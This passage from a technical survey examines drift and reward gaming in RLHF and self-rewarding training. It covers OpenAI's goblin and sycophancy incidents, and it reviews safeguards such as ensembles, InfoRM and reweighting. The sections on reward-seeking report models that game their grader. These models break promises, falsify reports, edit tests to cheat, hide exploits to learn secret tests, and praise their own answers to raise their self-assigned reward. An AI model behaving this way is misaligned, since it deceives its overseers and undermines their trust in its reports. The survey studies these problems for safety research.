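| Zephyr-7B, self-judging | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
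| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-judging | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

All four runs got worse in round 3. DICE lost most of what it had gained, and the self-judging Llama model ended below where it started. The self-judging Zephyr model fell only slightly, but it had already peaked in round 1. Both methods dropped by five to seven points on the Llama model, which ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain.

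Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round was part of the problem. The mathematics of DPO suggests another cause. Let π_0 be the policy at the start of the loop and π_SFT the model it came from. In round 1 the rater is

r_1 = β log(π_0 / π_SFT)

DICE resets the reference to the latest policy. If a round of DPO reaches its ideal optimum for this rater, the new policy is π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r_1/β). The rater for round 2 is then

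r_2 = β log(π_1 / π_0) = r_1 + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels whenever the rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so the new rater ranks answers exactly as the old one did. In this ideal case, DICE is a loop with a fixed reward model and a reset reference, and each round amplifies the same errors. Actual training differs from the ideal, and the length penalty and replayed pairs change the labels. Without those additions, the policy can learn only from the first round of DPO, however often it updates its rater.

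Zhang and colleagues found, using smaller models and a gold rater, that a separate reward model judges answers better than the policy's log-ratio does. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in one test. On 500 pairs of fresh answers from Zephyr-7B, the log-ratio agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, while a separate reward model trained on the same preferences agreed 62.4% of the time. The separate model used a standard training recipe, and better tuning might have helped it. It is probably too early to say that either kind of rater is always better.

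### A theory of self-consistency

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the gains in early rounds. They study a policy whose reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y|x)

Using this reward in the ideal solution from earlier, with the reference reset every round, gives

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · exp(log π_t / β) = π_t^(1 + 1/β)

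At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose the policy starts with three answers, at 50%, 30% and 20%. The first answer rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. The policy is then much more reliable if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, its probability has fallen from 30% to under 2%.

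The main theorem covers real training on a limited number of pairs. It limits how often the final policy gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less:

P(π_T(top answer) ≤ 1 − δ) ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds, and the symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms. The other quantities describe the policy's confidence:

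- c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top answer, over all prompts and all rounds. The theorem needs it to be above zero.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and also has to be positive.
- κ_0 is the average of 1/π_0(top answer) over prompts, so it is large when the starting policy is unsure.

The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy exactly.

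Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ_0 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a loop can recover from a poor start. But their definition of c also covers the starting policy, so κ_0 can't be larger than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very weak for long answers. If the most likely answer is 500 tokens long and each token has a 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−23, and the bound stays above one until n reaches roughly 10^23 pairs.

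The theorem guarantees that the final policy will be confident in the answer it rates highest, not that people would agree with that answer. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theory could still explain some real gains, because if a pretrained model's highest-rated answer is usually right, making the model more confident in it will improve the answers it samples. The theory can't explain how a policy would correct a mistaken preference, and its reward differs from both the written scores in Yuan and colleagues' loop and the log-ratios in DICE.

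High confidence can also be a sign of failure. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) warns that training only on self-generated feedback can reinforce a model's biases and make its answers less varied until training collapses. A policy that gives one answer to each prompt with near certainty would fully satisfy Fu and colleagues' theorem.

### Sixty runs of one small model

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that removed almost every outside standard from the reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, and after each answer asked it what reward from 0 to 9 it would give, without providing any criteria. The model's number became the reward for its answer, while the rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong also told the model in the question that it was in training and could use the chance to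 shape itself.

The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, with questions about its feelings and the risks of AI, along with some moral dilemmas. Each run took 600 steps. At every step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts, and training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for that prompt.

All 60 runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, some wrote blissful answers, some answered like a Party loyalist, and some produced hyphenated word salad. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identities it gave ranged from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China". Many trained models also said they were conscious, but Zhong found that many of these had started answering yes to any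 question.

In at least one run, the model learned to praise its answer within the answer itself, calling it a complete and well-structured draft that deserved full marks. If an answer that happens to contain praise is rated higher, training makes praise more common, even if the model doesn't understand that it is exploiting a rater. The same weights then produce both the praise and the next rating.

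The runs ended with different personas, as one would expect when the reward changes with the policy. With a fixed reward model, every run has the same optimum. Here, a small chance difference in the first few steps changes the model that gives the later rewards, and no outside signal pulls the runs back together. The results also show the limits of Fu and colleagues' theory for rewards of this kind. A log-probability reward would have strengthened the model's original answer about who made it, but when the reward came from asking for a numerical rating, the model stopped giving that answer in some runs.

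Zhong describes the work as "mostly a toy project" and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The model, with 2 billion parameters, is very small by current standards, and questions about its inner life have no agreed answer that might have kept the ratings steady. The same loop might drift much less on prompts about tax law or software bugs, where even a small model's ratings would correlate somewhat with correctness.

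## Has drift or gaming of this kind appeared in deployed models?

Drift has appeared in deployed models. The clearest cases come from OpenAI, which has explained two of its own mistakes in some detail. In one, a reward led ChatGPT to mention goblins, and in the other, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users. The evidence for gaming, in which a policy infers what its rater will reward and produces it, is newer and less direct. Most of it comes from coding tasks and from intermediate versions of a model, not the version OpenAI released.

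### How the goblins got in

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to count those too. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

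A few months later, GPT-5.4 was mentioning the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI found that most goblin mentions were in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest. Part of the reason was that the personality's instructions asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. But goblin mentions also seemed to increase from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

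The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that the policy had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in roughly half of them.

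OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the frequency of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. The formula for the ideal policy adjusts the probabilities of answers to each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts should not affect answers to other prompts. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns on some prompts can appear in its answers to others.

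The habit then spread through the model's own answers, because OpenAI reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's lead researcher asked it for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI worked around the problem by instructing Codex not to mention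 creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

### What OpenAI doesn't say

OpenAI never explains what kind of reward the Nerdy signal was. It may have been a reward model trained on human comparisons, or a language model grading answers against a written description of the personality, which involves no preference data. Either one could have given systematically higher scores to answers that mention creatures, and the policy would have drifted towards them in the same way. But only the first would make this a deployed example of the loop in the earlier experiments. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people were labelling new answers in the meantime, so the loop may not have been closed.

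The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the increase in creature words comes from the audit and the timing. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without that reward to check whether the increase still occurred. Creature words did become rarer in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but withdrawing the Nerdy instructions would have had that effect even if the reward had played no part. The increase in GPT-5.5 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned the habit from its predecessors' answers, or the same reward may still have been active during its training.

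Other research makes the first source plausible. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. After the first step, that output consisted only of numbers. A keyword search found the trait in 55.6% of answers from the first generation and 21.1% from the tenth, compared with none of the base model's 300 answers. So a trait can fade slowly once nothing rewards it. The trait faded even more slowly when measured with a probe of the models' internal activations, which suggests that keyword counts can understate how much of a trait remains.

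Filtering may not get rid of it either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up during supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but leaving the prompts out did not, so something in the remaining answers must have produced it. OpenAI gives no figures on how well its own filter worked.

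### Flattery, with human help

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which people supplied part of the faulty signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

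A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the users' signal scores it two points above. If those scores stay fixed, the flattering answer trails by 0.4 points with 80% of the weight on the main signal, and leads by 0.2 with 60%. If the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the ideal policy divides the odds of flattery by about 55 in the first case and multiplies them by about 7 in the second.

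New answers written during training have no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, so OpenAI must have predicted how users would react to them, probably with a learned model, although OpenAI doesn't say so. Even perfect predictions would have been a problem, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Fresh human feedback therefore does not automatically prevent drift. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's weekly loop compared two answers to the same prompt. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually rating a single answer about their own plans or an argument with a colleague, and may well prefer to hear that they are right.

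### Which checks failed, and who noticed?

Before launch, the GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results. But none of the launch checks tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

The A/B test had the same weakness as a benchmark whose judge shares the reward model's biases. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward, so a policy that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would do well on the test.

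Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

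People were also the first to notice the goblins. Users complained about the tone, a safety researcher asked for a count of the word, and employees noticed the creatures again as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked to point to the cause.

It matters that these people were using the models, not labelling preference pairs. OpenAI says one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. A labeller who sees one pair at a time might reasonably prefer the answer with the goblin, and so might the next labeller. Neither would see that the model now does it constantly, because how often a habit occurs is a property of the policy that a single comparison can't show.

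### Is any of this gaming?

A policy games its rater when it gives an answer because it believes the rater rewards that answer. A drifting policy may give the same answer out of habit. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change only what the model believes about the rater. For example, if a model that keeps mentioning goblins learns that its rater dislikes them, it should stop if it was gaming the rater and continue if it was acting out of habit.

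OpenAI hasn't published such a test for the goblins or the flattery. Drift is the simpler explanation for both. The goblins spread to answers that the Nerdy reward never scored, and they could have passed to new models through training examples. Neither process requires a policy to have any information about its rater. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that wrongly predicted that every grader would reward goblins would behave the same way. The self-rating models that learned to praise their own answers are ambiguous for the same reason.

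Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran the test on other behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and related problems. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is close to gaming as defined here. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

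Reward hacking, the use of tricks to get an undeserved reward, is different from reward-seeking. A model may have learned to skip difficult software tests without thinking about who runs them. A model that does think about its grader isn't necessarily reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, notes that a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it.

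### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To make their models believe a claim about what the grader likes, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of staff meetings, that treat the claim as an established fact. If a capable model were only told the claim in its prompt, it might not believe it, or might suspect a test and choose the answer that would make it look good.

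A single belief leaves the result unclear. If a model learns that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, it may start writing them because it assumes that users like them too. So each model learned two opposed claims, for example that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

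gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

R is the share of the model's programs that have feature f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The researchers repeated this with two other features of coding style. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with a fictional European law. They used log-odds for averages across different tasks, because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move.

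To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader or users. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think this version hadn't learned its role very well. That may be right, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap over training more than its absolute size.

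### More training, more attention to the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was set against. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

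Choosing between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
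|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It nearly stopped lying once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

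Højmark and colleagues then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On the comprehension question, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

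Only the o3 run shows reward-seeking growing from one checkpoint to the next, and most of the tests in the study were short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect with the same method on Olmo 3, whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but didn't find it. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean a poor set-up. Still, it counts against any claim that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model seek reward.

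The evidence is thinner for publicly released models. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's secret tests. This behaviour was clearly aimed at the grader, but METR didn't vary what the model believed. They also cite Anthropic's findings about its own models during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the strongest of these findings because it suggests the model was using information about its grader to earn reward.

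### Measuring the pressure behind a trait

OpenAI needed a special investigation, months after the first complaints, to trace the goblins to one reward among many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to make such work more systematic with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its researchers, who include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, say that the current debate about why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments. With measurements, people could test those arguments against each other, and developers could see which cause to remove.

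The formula for the ideal policy gives a much simpler version of such a measurement. It isn't Apollo's framework, but it shows what a number of this kind can do. If some answers to a prompt have a trait and others don't, one ideal round of training changes the odds of the trait as follows:

new odds = old odds × E[exp(r/β) | trait] / E[exp(r/β) | no trait]

The fraction measures how strongly the reward favors the trait. Suppose that mentioning a goblin adds 0.05 points to any answer's score and β is 0.1. The fraction is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the reference policy is reset each round, the odds grow 148-fold after ten rounds, and a word that used to appear in one answer in 10,000 appears in about one in 70.

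OpenAI's audit found the direction of this pressure in most datasets, but the company hasn't published its size. The fraction also covers only one of the ways the goblins spread. In OpenAI's account, nothing rewarded goblins in answers given without the Nerdy instructions, so the fraction for those answers should have been close to one. Goblins must have become more common in them through the shared weights or reused training data. These routes need different fixes, since removing a reward doesn't remove goblins already in the fine-tuning data.

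Reward-seeking will be harder to trace to its source than a model's overuse of a particular word. Almost every task rewards a model for satisfying the grader, so the tendency may build up in small amounts across the whole of training rather than come from a single reward.

### From task graders to preference reward models

The o3 results apply only partly to preference training. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers any grader, including a reward model, but they limit their claims to the kind of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation, and a coding model to what earns it in code.

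A test suite's criteria are also easier to predict than a reward model's. The policy has a clear target, which is to pass the tests, and it can sometimes find and read them. Nobody has written down what a preference reward model scores highly, and even its developers may not know. A policy can drift towards high-scoring responses without any information about what earns a high score, but it would need some to game the reward model.

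Published research extensively discusses reward models' bias toward long answers, so a policy could learn about it there. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about reward model preferences, and the model then behaved accordingly. So gaming a preference reward model is possible. But the researchers supplied the knowledge deliberately, and the experiment doesn't show how often a policy would learn and use it unprompted.

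The order of training may matter too. Reward-seeking seems to have grown in o3 during training on task graders. If the same happens in other models, a policy that gets its preference training last, as Rufus-Air did, would begin that training when it is most inclined to look for what a grader rewards.

The same method could test this directly. Researchers could train one copy of a chat model to believe that its reward model scores long answers higher and that users prefer short ones, train another copy to believe the reverse, and measure the gap between the two copies before and after several rounds of DPO. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

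## Which safeguards work without new human labels?

Developers who can't collect fresh labels can still deal with a reward model's errors by limiting how far the policy moves, lowering doubtful scores, making better use of existing comparisons, or keeping to prompts similar to those in the reward model's training data. Some of these methods add knowledge of what people prefer, while others only slow the policy's use of wrong scores. Slowing can be well worth doing. In the worked example with padded answers, stopping at round 2 would have prevented all the later damage, although the reward model would still have scored padding too highly. A length penalty adds knowledge, because the developer supplies the judgement that extra words don't deserve extra points, but it addresses only a fault that somebody has already found.

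### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A KL penalty leaves the reward model's scores unchanged and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that this still maximises a wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies. The penalty also limits good changes along with bad ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that with a single reward model they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and that this significantly reduced quality.

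Some recent large training runs use no KL penalty. The examples in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* train reasoning, where rules can often check the answer, so there are fewer wrong scores to exploit. These runs are therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the rater is a learned reward model.

Early stopping also limits movement, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs a second signal, such as a benchmark or one of the warning signs described below.

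### Can caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with offline DPO at three values of β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), where a higher β pulls the policy more strongly towards its reference. They then trained each policy by reinforcement learning on GSM8K mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured true reward as the share of correct final answers, which required neither people nor a gold rater.

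Their measure of damage starts from the gap between two growth rates:

gap(t) = score(t) / (|score(0)| + ε) − accuracy(t) / (accuracy(0) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The damage is the area under this gap over the whole run, with negative gaps counted as zero. It came to 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

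This measure is hard to trust. The gap was negative for most of the training, which means that accuracy grew faster than the score, relative to where each began. Sahoo and colleagues instead took this as a sign that the reward models overestimated true performance. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because with ε at about 0.0000001, a later accuracy of 36% would give a gap of roughly −3 million. Whatever the cause, the measure turns negative values into zero, so the least conservative run gets the best result.

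The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β narrows the policy to a small range of answers, and that the policy then reaches the reward models' weak spots faster. But the three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy became slightly more varied during the online stage. The formula for the ideal policy also contradicts their argument, because a small β concentrates probability on a few high-scoring answers, while a large β keeps the policy close to its reference. The paper's appendix derives this relationship correctly, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to prove.

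The online stage also had a KL penalty whose weight was proportional to β, so for the same amount of movement, the most conservative policy faced a penalty nearly eight times as heavy as the least conservative one. A heavier penalty would normally reduce hacking, so this may not explain the result, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of offline training. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect ordering with p < 0.05, but three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

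The paper acknowledges that three values of β and one family of models are too few to generalise from. A cautious start may do little to protect a policy once it trains against a flawed reward model, but this study is very weak evidence that caution is harmful.

### Asking several reward models

A more selective safeguard is to lower the reward only where the reward model is uncertain, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. The usual way to find those places is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree.

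Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the plain average. Another, worst-case scoring, takes the lowest of the five. The third subtracts a charge for disagreement:

score = average − λ · variance

Suppose the five models score three answers, one of them good, one padded, and one a fluke that a single model badly overrates. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are:

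| Answer | True value | The five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluke | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The plain average ranks the fluke above the good answer. Both cautious methods correct that mistake, but all three methods rank the padded answer first because the five models give it similarly high scores.

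Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter gold rater in place of people. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. When the reward models were only used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious methods avoided overoptimisation entirely, and with the flipped labels the final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated it with no notable loss of quality.

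These are good results, but they depend on the models making different mistakes. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, the error in the average of k models has variance

Var(shared) + Var(own) / k

If the shared error and each model's own error both have a variance of 1, a single model's total error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01. Disagreement between the models reflects only their own errors, so penalizing it doesn't reduce the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the policy, which converges, as models are added, to the best policy for the ensemble's biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a shared error is harmless if it raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally, since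 the ranking stays the same. Harmful shared errors vary with the answer, as a bias toward longer answers does.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share such errors. The five in the experiment started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. They differed only in the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. If longer answers won more often in those comparisons, all five could learn to score longer answers higher.

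In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models. But even the separately pretrained ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because in several cases every member made a similar mistake. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute than a few extra fine-tuning runs.

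When several reward models are trained as an ensemble, their scores differ where the existing human comparisons leave the score undecided, which helps catch errors specific to one model. The ensemble adds no knowledge of human preferences, so it can't show where the comparisons consistently favor the wrong response, and those errors build up most reliably over rounds of training.

### Flagging unusual answers

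Another approach looks for answers that are unlike anything the starting policy wrote. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, S, and then computes the score from S alone. If X is the pair of answers and Y the human choice between them, training maximises

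I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the choice. The second penalizes it for keeping anything else about the answers, and c sets the size of the penalty. The aim is to stop the reward model from relying on features unrelated to preference.

Miao and colleagues then had GPT-4 label which of the trained policy's answers showed signs of reward hacking. In the compressed space, these answers lay far from the SFT model's answers, while the others stayed close. They measured this with Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the SFT model's answers vary little. An answer counts as an outlier if a normal distribution fitted to the SFT answers would produce one at least that far away less than 1% of the time. If the share of outliers rises during training, the developer has a reason to stop. The distance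 can also be added to the reward as a penalty, which limits how far answers move in the compressed space instead of constraining the policy word by word.

When GPT-4 compared policies based on Llama 2 7B, the InfoRM policy won on 64% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 10% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. It also beat a policy trained with worst-case scoring, by 44% to 18%. The results for harmlessness were less clear. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM by 38% to 30%. Adding the distance penalty put InfoRM ahead, by 34% to 27%.

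Compression can't remove a bias that the training data supports. If people chose the longer answer more than half the time, length helps predict their choices, and the first term rewards the model for keeping that information. The outlier test can also miss padding. In the worked example, a tenth of the starting policy's answers were already padded, so a padded answer might not look unusual even when almost every answer is padded. OpenAI's goblins raised the same difficulty, because only their number was unusual.

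The distance penalty doesn't add information about answer quality either, since it penalizes unusually good and unusually bad answers alike. The outlier rate may be more useful as a warning, especially if someone reads the flagged answers.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Unlike the safeguards so far, which leave the reward model's training data as it is, Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction gives more weight to the original comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. It targets the problem from the earlier straight-line example, in which the reward model's line fitted 100-word answers well but sloped the wrong way for 300-word ones. If a few of the old comparisons involved 300-word answers, giving them more weight would tilt the line the right way.

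Let π_1 be the policy that wrote the old answers and π_i the current one. Each comparison in the reward model's loss gets the weight

w = [π_i(winner|x) · π_i(loser|x)] / [π_1(winner|x) · π_1(loser|x)]

Each old pair of answers is weighted by how many times more likely the current policy is to write it than the policy that originally did. The probability that a person prefers the winner cancels out of this ratio, because people's choice between two answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them. With unlimited data, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, so training on the old pairs gives the same reward model that fresh labels would have given.

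Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model this way after every 100,000 answers and moved the KL reference to the latest policy each time. An 8-billion-parameter gold rater labelled the data and judged the results in place of people. On summarisation, three stages of retraining raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs. The gain was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, from 66.1% to 69.5%. The correction added only about a fifth to the training time.

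Much of the gain seems to come from moving the reference, however. One set of runs on the summarisation task separates the two changes:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the reference moved, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Reference moved and reward model reweighted, two stages | 68.6% |
| Reference moved and reward model reweighted, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, and reweighting for the other 4.2. The 4.2 is uncertain because these are single runs, and results for ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs in the main experiment. The group's later experiments with resets also showed clear gains without reweighting.

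In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues also greatly weakened the formula's weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that is e^50 times as likely under the current policy then counts only 5% more than a pair whose likelihood hasn't changed. The measurement from Anthropic's 2022 assistant would imply a ratio of about that size for two typical new answers. They tried powers up to 0.03 and found no clear trend, though every setting beat ordinary PPO.

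The weights had to be flattened because the exact ones become useless when the two policies differ a lot. A few old pairs then get nearly all the weight, so the reward model in effect trains only on those. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which gives the equivalent number of equally weighted pairs. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size for n pairs is about n · e^(−s²). For the 278,496 pairs in the summarisation experiments, that would be about 102,000 with s = 1, 5,100 with s = 2 and 34 with s = 3.

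The same problem appears in the paper's error bound, which grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The bound's sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Weighting cannot help if the policy has picked up a behavior that appears in none of the old answers. The method also requires the probabilities that the original model assigned to its answers, which developers rarely have for public datasets that mix answers from many models.

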